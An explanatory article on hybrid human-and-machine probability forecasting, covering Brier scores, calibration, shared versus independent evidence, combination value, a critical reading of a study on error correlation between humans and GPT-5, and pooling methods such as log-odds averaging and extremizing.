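# Combining human and machine forecasts without losing independent information

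## What a hybrid forecast is and how forecasts are scored

A probability forecast uses a number between 0 and 1 to express how likely an event is to happen by a stated date. A hybrid forecast draws on both human judgement and a machine's prediction. The machine may be a formula that extends a sales trend or a language model that searches the news.

Businesses have made hybrid forecasts for decades, mostly of demand for their products. Language models have made hybrid forecasts possible on many more subjects, because software can now estimate a probability for almost any question that a person can. The same event therefore often has both a human and a machine forecast. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) gives a typical example, in which a prediction market puts the probability of a cut in US interest rates at 70% and a language model puts it at 55%. Whether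 the model's 55% should change anyone's estimate depends on the evidence behind each forecast, which can't be determined from the two numbers alone.

### Scoring a forecast

A single probability forecast is hard to call right or wrong. If the market forecast is a 70% chance of a rate cut and no cut comes, the forecast may still have been sensible. So researchers score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities p and the outcomes y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

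Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. Suppose an analyst gives 0.9 to question A and 0.4 to question B, and then A happens and B does not. The errors are 0.1 and 0.4, their squares are 0.01 and 0.16, and the score is the mean of those, 0.085. A machine that gave 0.7 and 0.1 has squared errors of 0.09 and 0.01, and scores 0.05. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Two questions are far too few to tell skill from luck.)

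Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and reports 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 1 would give 0.30, and no report gives a lower expected score than 0.21. Statisticians call a score proper when the honest number is the best one to report. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, points out that absolute errors would lose this property and reward extreme answers. In the same example, the expected absolute error is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

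Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would stop weather forecasters from gaming their evaluations, and warned that anyone who answered only with zeros and ones without the skill to justify it "is fooling nobody but himself". Brier's version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ranges from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the modern score for a yes-or-no question. Some papers still use it, so comparing scores across papers requires knowing which version each one uses.

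ForecastBench is a running test that, according to Epoch AI, takes its questions from prediction markets and public databases and asks only about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a score of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with a tested record among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments) and 0.101 for the best language model of the time. By July 2026 the two were about level, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The gaps that matter are therefore only one or two hundredths wide. Scores can be compared only on a shared set of questions, since a forecaster can score well by sticking to easy ones.

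Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Brier's paper has an early example, a series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time; when they gave it less than 20%, it rained 7% of the time. They could tell when rain was more likely, but their high probabilities were too high.

Kolassa separates these two things by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

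Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration. Resolution is the credit for sorting cases into groups whose actual frequencies differ from the overall average. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is greatest when half the events happen. Kolassa's worked example has 64 forecasts and 30 events. Uncertainty is 0.249, resolution subtracts 0.061 and poor calibration adds 0.012, giving a score of 0.199 (the last digit differs because of rounding), most of which comes from the difficulty of the questions.

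The split matters for hybrids because good calibration takes little information. Anyone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can have perfect calibration by saying 30% every morning, but their resolution will be zero. Likewise, if a machine pulls all of an overconfident person's forecasts towards the middle, the score may improve a good deal even though the machine has added no evidence about any particular event. To avoid crediting a language model with this kind of improvement, Tiwari and colleagues first recalibrate the existing forecast on its own, then count only what the model adds beyond that.

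### Who the forecasters are

The simplest source is one person who knows the subject. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues write in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that people can spot breaks from past patterns because they can use information that isn't in the model. For example, a planner may hear of a competitor's closure long before it affects sales data. They also write that people stay too close to numbers they have already seen, find patterns in noise, and give ranges that are too narrow.

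Averaging a crowd's forecasts cancels some of these errors. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) retells the standard example: in 1906 Francis Galton visited a contest where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average came remarkably close. Errors cancel only to the extent that they are independent. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) describes dependence between forecasters, from common sources or a common education, as one of the main obstacles to combining their forecasts. In one of the studies that Fildes and colleagues introduce, small elite crowds beat larger ones. This result is the case for using superforecasters. A prediction market is another kind of crowd, whose members trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the probability.

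Statistical models forecast by extending a series of past numbers. They are consistent and take few resources to run, but they can't be used without such a series. In *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) found that only about 45% of the questions in their tournament clearly matched a data series. They had to build special models for elections and resignations, and most of their models of this kind either covered very few questions or forecast poorly.

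Language models can attempt the other 55%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that answer from the prompt alone, models that search for documents and use other tools, and models paired with a statistical forecaster. (It calls the last group "hybrid", which differs from the use here because no person need take part.) Developers often run the same question several times. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) averages ten independent runs per question. Its Brier score drops sharply between one run and five, and only modestly after that. Part of this gain is arithmetic, since the squared error of an average cannot exceed the average of the squared errors. The ten runs share the same training, though, so I would not count them as ten people who have read different things.

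### Four ways to join two forecasts

Most of what researchers have tried fits one of four designs, which differ in who sees what and when.

| Design | Who sees what | Who gives the final number | What data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Neither party sees the other's forecast | A formula, such as the simple average | None for a simple average; past forecasts from both parties, with outcomes, for fitted weights |
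| Human-as-feature | The machine receives the human forecast as one of its inputs | The machine | Many past human forecasts on similar questions, with outcomes, to train on |
| AI-as-adviser | The person sees the machine's forecast | The person | None to run; the person's forecasts with and without the advice, to judge whether it helped |
| Sequential | A fixed order decides: for example, the person forecasts first and then sees the machine's number | Whichever party or formula the rules name | A dated record of the forecasts at each step |

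The choice often depends on the last column. A company with years of weekly sales forecasts can train a machine on its planners' past judgements, but a ministry asking about a coup has no comparable record to use. Even fitted weights need some history. The system that Tiwari and colleagues built leaves the existing forecast unchanged until 150 earlier questions have resolved. AI-as-adviser requires almost nothing up front, which helps explain its appeal. But unless someone recorded a blind forecast, meaning one that the person made before seeing the machine's, there is no way to tell later how much of the final number was the person's own.

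*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a sequential design. One person makes a decision, and the system compares it with the machine's. If the two agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, more human effort is needed. On six datasets, from medical diagnosis to geopolitical forecasting, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a human majority vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. However, it works on yes-or-no decisions, and reducing a probability to a yes loses much of the information in it. A person who gives an event a 95% chance and a machine that gives it 55% would count as agreeing.

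A platform can also combine the designs by showing people the machine's forecast and then pooling their answers with that same forecast, which counts the machine's evidence twice.

### From managers' corrections to language models

Hybrid forecasting has two older roots. The first is the practice of adjusting computer forecasts by judgement. In a survey of 240 US corporations that Zellner and colleagues cite, only 11% used forecasting software, and 60% of those routinely adjusted its output. The adjustments often did harm, either because planners were optimistic or because they made small changes mainly to put their own stamp on the figure. One simple remedy, "50% model + 50% manager", improved accuracy. The second root is a debate psychologists have had since Paul Meehl's 1954 book about whether clinicians or formulas predict better. Formulas have mostly predicted better, but Mellers, Lu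 and McCoy note in *Predicting the future with humans and AI* that people still resist them.

Hybrid forecasting also grew out of the theory of combining forecasts. *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* (Clements, 2017) traces this theory to a 1963 article by George Barnard, in which the simple average of two airline traffic forecasts had smaller errors than either forecast. In 1969, John Bates and Clive Granger generalized this in *The Combination of Forecasts* by choosing the weights from each forecast's past errors. Twenty years later, *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) listed over 200 works and reported the near-unanimous finding that combining helps and that simple averages are often hard to improve on.

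A gain from combining forecasts can come from correcting a bias rather than from adding independent information, as one of Bates and Granger's own examples shows. They forecast the output of British utilities with a straight-line trend and an exponential trend, both based on the same series of past output. Clements reports a reworking in which the straight line had a total squared error of 263.3 and the exponential 84.4. Combining them, with a weight of 0.16 on the straight line, lowered the total to 78.8. The exponential trend was usually too high and the straight line too low, so combining them reduced the bias. Correcting the exponential forecasts for their own past bias, without using the straight line, gave a total of 77.0.

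Granger returned to the subject in 1989 and considered forecasters who have different information. Wallis (2011) explains the result in *Combining Forecasts*. If N forecasters share some evidence and each also holds a private piece, their average gives the shared evidence its full weight but each private piece only 1/N of its proper weight.

*The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* combined people's forecasts of 68 monthly series with each other's or with those of a simple smoothing formula. The combinations beat single forecasts, and averaging did far better than letting people merge the numbers by judgement. The largest step towards using hybrid forecasts for world events was the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Benjamin and colleagues entered SAGE, a system that showed people machine forecasts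 and then pooled the human and machine forecasts. In an eight-month trial with 1,085 users and 398 questions, SAGE beat a human-only baseline.

Its machines were mostly time-series models. Language models have since taken on roles that people used to fill. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), an agent revises a statistical baseline using documented evidence, which used to be the demand planner's job. Some designs also reduce the planner's role. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) starts from the finding that planners misjudge how far to raise a forecast. Its method keeps their involvement to a minimum and matches the performance of more traditional methods with 38% less planning time.

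Recent reviews classify hybrid forecasting systems in different ways. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025) lists statistical correction of human forecasts, human judgement as a model input (the human-as-feature design), and a process in which repeated human inputs refine the model. Pescetelli (2021), in *A Brief Taxonomy of Hybrid Intelligence*, classifies systems by the algorithm's role. The algorithm can be an assistant that finds information, a peer that makes its own forecasts, a facilitator that corrects for human biases, or a system-level operator that directs who works on what. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a later review, assesses whether systems combine humans and machines, outperform both and keep learning. It finds large gaps in how the field handles trust and correlated forecasts.

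These schemes are useful for other purposes, but they don't specify whose evidence influences the final forecast. Pescetelli's "peer" could be a model whose forecast a formula averages with one a person made without seeing it, or a model whose forecast the person reads before answering. The person's knowledge can affect the final forecast very differently in these two arrangements.

### The central problem

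In the earlier example, the analyst's forecasts were 0.9 and 0.4, and the machine's were 0.7 and 0.1. If the analyst adopts the machine's numbers, the analyst's score improves from 0.085 to 0.05, which an evaluation would count as a success. But if the analyst's 0.9 on question A was based on a conversation with an official that the machine had no access to, the final forecast loses that information. Keeping the analyst's 0.9 and taking the machine's 0.1 would have scored 0.01. Nobody could have known in advance which number to trust on which question, but a record of both forecasts over many questions could have shown when the analyst's disagreements were worth following. When designing SAGE, Benjamin and colleagues worried that users who trust the models too much may stop adding what they privately know. A forecaster who is less accurate overall can still add useful information. In the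 study by Tiwari and colleagues, the best single language model had a Brier score about 25% worse than the recalibrated existing forecasts, yet a weighted combination that included the language models improved on those forecasts by 3.35%. A final forecast can therefore be more accurate than the human's and still leave out information only the human had, and comparing those two scores won't reveal the loss.

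## Independent information and how to measure it

We need to define independent information before we can tell whether a final forecast has left out something only the human knew. It is evidence about the outcome that one forecast reflects and the other does not. Shared information is evidence that both forecasts reflect, and a combination must count it only once. How much of the evidence is shared can change the correct combined forecast by tens of percentage points.

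### One pair of forecasts, several right answers

Suppose a human and a machine would both give an event a 50% chance before researching it. After research, the human's forecast is 25% and the machine's is 80%. What should someone who receives both forecasts believe?

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A forecast of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. The human went from odds of 1 to 1/3, so the human's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, while the machine's has a ratio of 4.

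If the evidence is separate, the ratios multiply. The joint odds are 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, which is a probability of 57%. ("Separate" has an exact meaning here: for someone who already knew the outcome, seeing the human's evidence would be no help in guessing the machine's.)

Now suppose the human and the machine had both read the same news story, which has a ratio of 2. The human's 1/3 is then the story's 2 times 1/6 from private information, and the machine's 4 is the story's 2 times 2 from private information. Counting the story once gives odds of 2 × 1/6 × 2 = 2/3, or 40%, so the right answer is 17 points lower than before, although both forecasts are the same.

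| Evidence that both forecasts include | Joint odds | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4/3 | 57% |
| A clue with ratio 2 | 2/3 | 40% |
| A clue with ratio 4, which is all the machine had | 1/3 | 25% |
| A clue with ratio 1/3, which is all the human had | 4 | 80% |
| A clue with ratio 8 | 1/6 | 14% |

In the last row, both parties saw the same strongly favourable clue, and each also has private evidence against the event, so the right answer is below both forecasts. The simple average, 52.5%, is wrong in every row.

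Counting shared evidence twice can be worse than ignoring the machine. If the right answer is 40%, a forecast's expected Brier score exceeds the best possible one by its squared distance from 0.40. That excess is 0.029 for someone who treats the evidence as separate and answers 57%, but 0.0225 for someone who never looks at the machine and stays at 25%. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect. They describe overlap as the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the human knows. In their model, a weak AI can make the human's forecasts worse at intermediate overlap, even though its own forecasts are informative. They also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, provided the AI keeps drawing on a fixed pool of sources. That is a strong assumption, because a model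 that gains web search or access to a company's files has a different pool.

### Contact, disagreement and accuracy

The size of the independent information in a machine's forecast is the improvement it allows for someone who already makes the best possible use of the human's:

value of machine given human = best Brier score from the human forecast alone − best Brier score from both forecasts

Amin and colleagues call what an AI's forecast adds to a human's the marginal value of the AI's information. It can't be negative, because anyone can ignore the AI's forecast. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the same quantity for any pair of forecasters and point out that it can also be calculated as the value of the human given the machine. This second version is the relevant one for anyone worried about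 losing what the human knows.

Blind forecasts cannot influence each other, but they can still draw on the same information, such as a poll that both the analyst and the model have read. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a less obvious case. The best language models in its first round had all received the crowd's forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Averaging those models with the crowd would count the crowd's forecast twice, although nobody in the crowd had seen a model's answer.

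Disagreement between forecasters is a poor sign of independent information. A forecaster who adds a random number to every estimate will disagree with everyone and contribute nothing. But forecasters who agree can have a good deal of independent information. If two people start at 50%, see independent evidence and both arrive at 70%, each person's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Multiplying the ratios gives joint odds of 49/9, so their combined forecast should be about 84%.

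Accuracy is only loosely related to independent information. If both forecasts are well calibrated and the machine's Brier score is 0.02 better, the machine must add at least 0.02 to what the human has, since someone with both forecasts could just use the machine's. The machine may add far more, and the gap between the scores does not show how much the human adds to the machine. Amin and colleagues prove that a signal's value to someone who already has the other signal, divided by its value alone, can be any number from zero upwards. Their example of a large ratio is a rare disease. With made-up numbers, suppose 1% of patients have the disease and a doctor treats only when its probability is above 50%. The doctor's observations and the AI's are each 20 times as likely if the patient has the disease as if not, and are independent of each other in both cases. Either one alone raises the probability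 to 17%, which is too low for treatment, while the two together raise it to 80%.

### Why calibration isn't enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that knowing two forecasters are well calibrated isn't enough to combine them safely for yes-or-no decisions. Any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no will, in some situations, be less accurate than the worst forecaster, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The only exception is that the rule can safely follow a forecaster who gives exactly 0 or 1, rather than, say, 0.95, because a calibrated forecaster is never wrong when certain.

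This made-up set of 30 questions shows how it happens.

| Number of questions | First forecast | Second forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Did not happen |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Happened |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Happened |
| 14 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Did not happen |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Each gave a probability of 0.6 on ten questions, where six of the events happened, and 0.3 on the other twenty, where six also happened. When forecasts are rounded to yes or no, each forecaster is right on 20 of the 30 questions, but their average is right on only 14. They disagree on twelve questions, where the average is 0.45 and rounds to no, and all twelve events happened.

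Averaging does better on Brier scores. Each forecaster scores 0.220 and the average scores 0.211, and under squared error an average can never be worse than the less accurate of the two forecasts. Still, anyone who had noticed that these events happen exactly when the forecasters disagree could have scored zero. Each forecast therefore has a great deal to add to the other, but neither forecaster's own record shows this. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs either independence, which nobody can ensure between a human and an algorithm, or data on how both forecasts and the outcomes vary together.

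### Combination value

The simplest use of such data is to ask how far the first forecast should have moved towards the second. Let e be the first forecast's error (forecast minus outcome) and d the disagreement (second forecast minus first). Moving a fraction λ of the way changes the error from e to e + λd. Writing E for the average over questions, the new Brier score is

E[(e + λd)²] = E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²]

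The first term is the old score. The rest is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point gives the best step and the gain:

best step = −E[de] / E[d²]

combination value = E[de]² / E[d²]

Tiwari and colleagues use this quantity to judge what a language model adds to an existing forecast. The sign of E[de] determines whether the first forecast should move toward the second. It is negative if the second forecast tends to be lower than the first when the first was too high, and higher when the first was too low. If it is zero, no fixed step helps, however large the disagreements are. If it is positive, the best step is away from the second forecast.

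Suppose E[d²] is 0.04, a typical disagreement of 20 points, and E[de] is −0.008. The best step is then 0.2 of the way to the second forecast, and the gain is 0.0016. If the first forecaster scored 0.100, the combination scores 0.0984. A simple average, which goes halfway, would score 0.102, and the second forecast alone would score 0.124. The second forecaster is therefore 24% worse alone but still improves the combination if given a small enough weight.

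Starting from the second forecaster, the best step is 0.8 and the gain is 0.0256. Both starting points lead to the same blend, but adding the first forecaster to the second gains sixteen times as much as adding the second to the first. If the first is a person and the second a machine, the larger gain measures how much a system would lose by dropping the person.

Combination value and accuracy can move in opposite directions. When Tiwari and colleagues showed language models the existing market or crowd forecast, the models' own Brier score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979, but their combination value fell by just over half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072.

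The measure has two weaknesses. The first is that it can be positive even when the second forecast adds no information. For example, suppose an overconfident forecaster gives 0.9 to events that happen 70% of the time and 0.1 to events that happen 30% of the time, while a second forecaster always answers 0.5. The best combination moves the first forecast halfway toward the second, which turns 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.1 into 0.3, for a gain of 0.04. All of this gain comes from recalibrating the first forecast. Recalibrating it beforehand, as Tiwari and colleagues do, reduces the constant forecast's combination value to zero.

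This measure can also miss independent information. In the set of 30 questions above, combination value is only 0.009 out of a possible 0.220. When two people both say 70% on separate evidence, d is zero and any weighted average of their forecasts is still 70%. Guo and colleagues describe a more general method, which is to train one model to predict outcomes from the first forecast alone and another to predict them from both, then compare the models' scores. With enough data, this method would find the pattern in the 30 questions. In a crowdsourced experiment, they found that AI models with more to add by this measure improved people's performance more.

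The flexible method will also find patterns that don't exist, so Guo and colleagues recommend fitting on some questions and scoring on others. Combination value needs the same precaution. Its formula divides one square by another, so the estimate can't be negative even if the second forecaster guesses at random. With 100 questions and a score of 0.10 for the first forecaster, random guessing would produce an apparent gain of about 0.001 on average.

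Real gains are about that size, so measuring them takes a long record. In the example with a gain of 0.0016, roughly 250 unrelated questions are needed for E[de] to be two standard errors from zero. When Tiwari and colleagues tested their full system on 1,173 later questions, the gain was 0.0023, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0049.

The forecasts must also be scored against actual outcomes. ForecastBench provisionally scores unresolved market questions against the platform's latest crowd forecast. This is sensible for a running leaderboard but would be useless for measuring what a model adds to that crowd, since any departure from the crowd would tend to count as an error.

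### When nobody knows how good the machine is

Often there is no record of how a model's past forecasts turned out. A scientist with a new language model can collect a thousand forecasts in an afternoon, but the experiments that would test them take months. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when the scientist can use the model and be sure they won't regret it.

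In the basic model, the truth is a normally distributed quantity, and the human forecast H and the AI forecast A are each a multiple of the truth plus normally distributed error. H is already calibrated. The person knows how much A varies and how closely it follows H, since both can be measured without outcomes. The only unknown is how closely A follows the truth, and the person has a range of possible values for it. The person wants a rule of the form H + bA that has a lower squared error than H alone for every value in that range.

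If the relationship with the truth were known, some b would help whenever the AI had anything non-redundant to offer. Under uncertainty the requirement is stricter. It is enough that A surely has some minimum positive covariance with the truth and that, for a given truth, the two parties' errors are not positively correlated. (Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, before rescaling to a correlation.) If the errors may be positively correlated, the exact condition for a positive b is

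γ < δ × Var(H | truth) / Var(H)

Here δ is the smallest covariance between A and the truth that the person considers possible, γ is the largest possible covariance between the two errors, and the fraction is the share of the variation in H that is noise. Byun and Wilder interpret this as a narrow range of conditions, since the more the errors covary, the better the AI must be and the worse the human must be.

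The condition reduces to c < δ, where c is the known covariance between the two forecasts. Knowing c ties γ to δ, and substituting the expression for γ from the paper's appendix gives this simpler form. The AI's forecast must be certain to covary more with the truth than with the human's forecast. The guaranteed gain is then (δ − c)² / Var(A). For a calibrated human, the condition is equivalent to being certain that E[de] is negative, so the theorem and combination value both depend on E[de].

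For example, let the truth have variance 1 and each forecast variance 0.5, with a covariance of 0.3 between the forecasts. If the person is sure that the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.4, the guaranteed gain is 0.1² / 0.5 = 0.02, against a human squared error of 0.5. At that minimum the two errors have a covariance of +0.1, so positively correlated errors don't rule out a guarantee. The person needs a defensible value for δ, which they can't get by comparing the two forecasts with each other.

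Byun and Wilder extend the result for uncorrelated or negatively correlated errors to decisions about whether to invest and to some models with non-normal distributions. They then test whether real errors have the required structure.

### The 0.963 correlation

One study's first dataset has 7,383 human forecasts on 181 ForecastBench questions. The researchers compared these with GPT-5's forecasts and found a correlation of 0.963 between the human and model errors. They then tried prompts meant to make the model's errors differ from people's.

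| Prompt | Model's score alone | Error correlation with humans | Score of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 0.963 | 0.154 |
| Estimate the humans' error and correct for double | 0.506 | 0.995 | 0.154 |
| Give an "unreasonable" forecast opposite to the usual one | 0.216 | 0.498 | 0.153 |
| Reason differently from its own first attempt | 0.461 | 0.966 | 0.154 |
| Reason differently from a human rationale | 0.453 | 0.985 | 0.154 |
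| Disregard background and resolution criteria | 0.439 | 0.967 | 0.154 |

The human forecasts scored 0.514 before recalibration and 0.154 after, so no prompt achieved more than a trivial gain. Byun and Wilder conclude that current models are in the difficult, positively correlated regime and that prompting won't reliably get them out of it. They suggest training models to complement people instead.

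A high correlation between two forecasters' errors is much weaker evidence that they make the same mistakes than it appears to be. The error in any forecast of a yes-or-no event has two parts, the distance from the forecast to the true chance and the distance from the true chance to the outcome, which is 0 or 1. The second part is luck, and it is identical for everyone who forecasts that question. Suppose every event has an even chance, and two forecasters each answer 0.5 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The luck has a variance of 0.25, and each person's noise adds 0.01. Their errors correlate at 0.25 / 0.26 = 0.96, although their mistakes are unrelated.

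The correlation between forecasters' errors hardly changes when their forecasts differ because of knowledge instead of noise. Suppose the true chance is 0.5, plus or minus 0.1 for one clue and plus or minus 0.1 for another, and each forecaster sees a different clue. They share no evidence, and combining their clues would improve the score from 0.24 to 0.23. Yet the correlation of their errors is 0.23 / 0.24, again 0.96.

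Byun and Wilder's theorem concerns covariance for a given truth, not this raw correlation. For yes-or-no events, that means measuring covariance separately for the events that happened and those that didn't. In the two-clue example that covariance is very slightly negative, so the errors satisfy the theorem's favourable condition even though their raw correlation seems to rule it out.

The human score of 0.514 is a separate problem. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and picking a number at random between 0 and 1 scores 0.33 on average. Even assigning the forecasts to the wrong questions couldn't push the score above 0.5, unless the forecasts were also too high or too low overall. Karger and colleagues scored human forecasts from the same benchmark at 0.096 for the superforecasters' median and 0.121 for the public's. Medians do better than individuals, but not by a factor of five. The result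 for the "unreasonable" prompt is also suspicious, because a model told to go against typical forecasters scored twice as well as the same model prompted to forecast as well as it could.

Reversing the outcomes on many or all questions, so that yes was coded as no and no as yes, would produce both oddities. This is only a suspicion, because Byun and Wilder's appendix gives the number of questions and forecasts but not how they coded the outcomes. Reversing the outcomes would also inflate the error correlation. For example, if true chances are 0.1 or 0.9 and each forecaster has unrelated noise of 0.1, it raises the correlation from 0.90 to 0.99.

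The last column of the table should be better evidence, because it measures what the model adds after recalibrating the human forecast. Recalibration would correct even a complete reversal of the outcomes. But the combining rule described for the paper's simulations never takes a negative step. If the ForecastBench runs used that rule on reversed outcomes, a useful model's forecasts would have appeared to point the wrong way and received a weight of zero. The combined score would then have equaled the human score, and the two do match to three decimals in every row except the contrarian one. So these results can't establish that GPT-5 had nothing to add. Tiwari and colleagues did find a gain, using weaker models on 912 crowd questions from ForecastBench's public data. The score fell from 0.0582 to 0.0552, and the interval for the change excludes zero.

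Byun and Wilder's second dataset is more convincing. Forecasters predicted effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments, so the randomness of a yes-or-no outcome doesn't dominate the errors. GPT-5-mini's errors had a correlation of only 0.216 with the humans' errors, and adding its forecasts reduced the recalibrated human error by about 3%. The contrarian prompt produced the least accurate version of the model, with an error of 0.0351 instead of 0.0285, but that version was the most useful to combine with human forecasts. Its errors had a correlation of −0.338 with the humans' errors, and adding its forecasts reduced the recalibrated human error by about 6%.

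For yes-or-no events, combination value is the better measure. The disagreement d is one forecast minus the other, so chance in the outcome does not affect it. Chance does affect the error e, but its effect cancels out in the average E[de]. Combination value is also in units of Brier score, so it shows how much there is to gain, whereas a correlation of 0.96 could accompany a worthless second opinion or one that halves the avoidable error. The measurement is reliable only if both parties forecast blind, the first forecast is recalibrated, and the questions were not used to fit the step.

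Even a careful estimate may hold only for the kind of question used to produce it. Byun and Wilder fitted a combination on all but one topic of the survey experiments and applied it to the topic left out. This worked as well as fitting within the topic for agenda setting, but the squared error was six times as large for immigration attitudes.

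## Pooling forecasts made separately

The human and the machine each make a forecast without seeing the other's, so the pool starts with the information from both. Any loss of information happens in the formula that combines the forecasts.

### Three kinds of average

The analyst gave question A a probability of 0.9 and question B 0.4, while the machine gave them 0.7 and 0.1. A happened and B did not. The simple average of the two forecasts is 0.8 for A and 0.25 for B. A weighted average lets one forecast count for more. If the analyst gets a quarter of the weight and the machine gets the rest, the weighted average is 0.75 for A and 0.175 for B.

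Averaging log-odds means converting each probability to odds, taking the logarithms, averaging them and converting the result back to a probability. On question A the odds are 9 and 7/3. Averaging their logarithms is the same as taking the square root of their product, which gives odds of √21, or about 4.58, and a probability of 0.82.

| Forecast | Question A | Question B | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
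| Analyst alone | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.085 |
| Machine alone | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Simple average | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.051 |
| Weighted average, a quarter on the analyst | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.047 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.039 |

Two questions aren't enough to show which formula is best, and the formulas give nearly the same result on moderate forecasts. For the interest rate cut that a market put at 70% and a language model at 55%, the simple average is 62.5% and the log-odds average is 62.8%. The choice matters more when a forecast is close to 0 or 1. Going from 90% to 99% takes about as much evidence as going from 50% to 92%, and the log-odds scale reflects this, so a very confident forecast moves the log-odds average a lot. If one forecaster says 50% and the other says 0.1%, the simple average is 25% and the log-odds average is 3%. Using the log-odds average here is sensible if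 the second forecaster has strong evidence, but a serious mistake if they were careless.

### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) give an example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it and estimate the chance that it is the two-headed coin. The right forecast is 2/3 after heads and 0 after tails. If both forecasters saw the same flip and it came up heads, the right combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw different flips and both came up heads, the right combined forecast is 4/5, but the average of their forecasts is still 2/3.

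The two flips can also give different results. If one forecaster sees heads and the other sees tails, their forecasts are 2/3 and 0, which average to 1/3, but the right answer is 0 because a two-headed coin can't land tails. If both see heads, the average is 2/3 and the right answer is 80%. Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but their average is too close to 1/2 in both cases.

Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that this happens quite generally when calibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events differ. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) restates the result and adds that the gap grows as the forecasts become more diverse. A short calculation shows why. Let m be the simple average, y the outcome and d the difference between the two forecasts. The covariance of a calibrated forecast with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance. From this it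 follows that

Cov(m, y) = Var(m) + E[d²] / 4

The last term would be zero if the average were calibrated. Because it is positive, the best-fitting line for the actual frequency as a function of the average has a slope greater than 1, equal to 1 + E[d²] / (4 Var(m)). In the coin example the slope is 1.5, so when the average moves 10 points away from the base rate, the actual frequency on that line moves 15 points.

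The argument holds only if the forecasters are calibrated. If their forecasts differ because each one adds random noise to the same estimate, each forecaster is overconfident, and averaging helps by cancelling the noise.

### Pushing the average outwards

The usual remedy is extremizing, which means moving an average closer to 0 or 1. On the log-odds scale it takes one multiplication:

log-odds of the pool = a × (average of the log-odds)

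If a is 1, this is the plain average. For the two forecasters in the previous section who each reached 70% from separate evidence, setting a to 2 gives the right answer, 84%. If they had both read the same article and nothing else, the right answer would be 70%, so a should be 1.

Wang and colleagues describe a different method, by Ranjan and Gneiting, that applies the beta distribution function to the simple average. They say the symmetric form of this function raises averages above 0.5 and lowers those below it. With both parameters set to 2, an average of 0.8 becomes 0.90 and an average of 0.25 becomes 0.16.

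How far to push the average forecast outwards depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Satopää and colleagues model an event that happens if many small pieces of evidence add up to more than zero, where each forecaster sees only some of the pieces. For two forecasters who each see 30% of the evidence, their formula gives a typical ideal multiplier of 2.6 if the two share none of what they see, 1.5 if they share half of it and 1 if they share all of it. These multipliers apply to a scale very similar to log-odds. They conclude that averaging suits forecasters who work closely together, while people who study different sources need a combined forecast more extreme than the average. The ideal multiplier also varies from question to question and can be negative. In their model, a small push outwards is more likely to help than to harm, though there is always some chance of harm.

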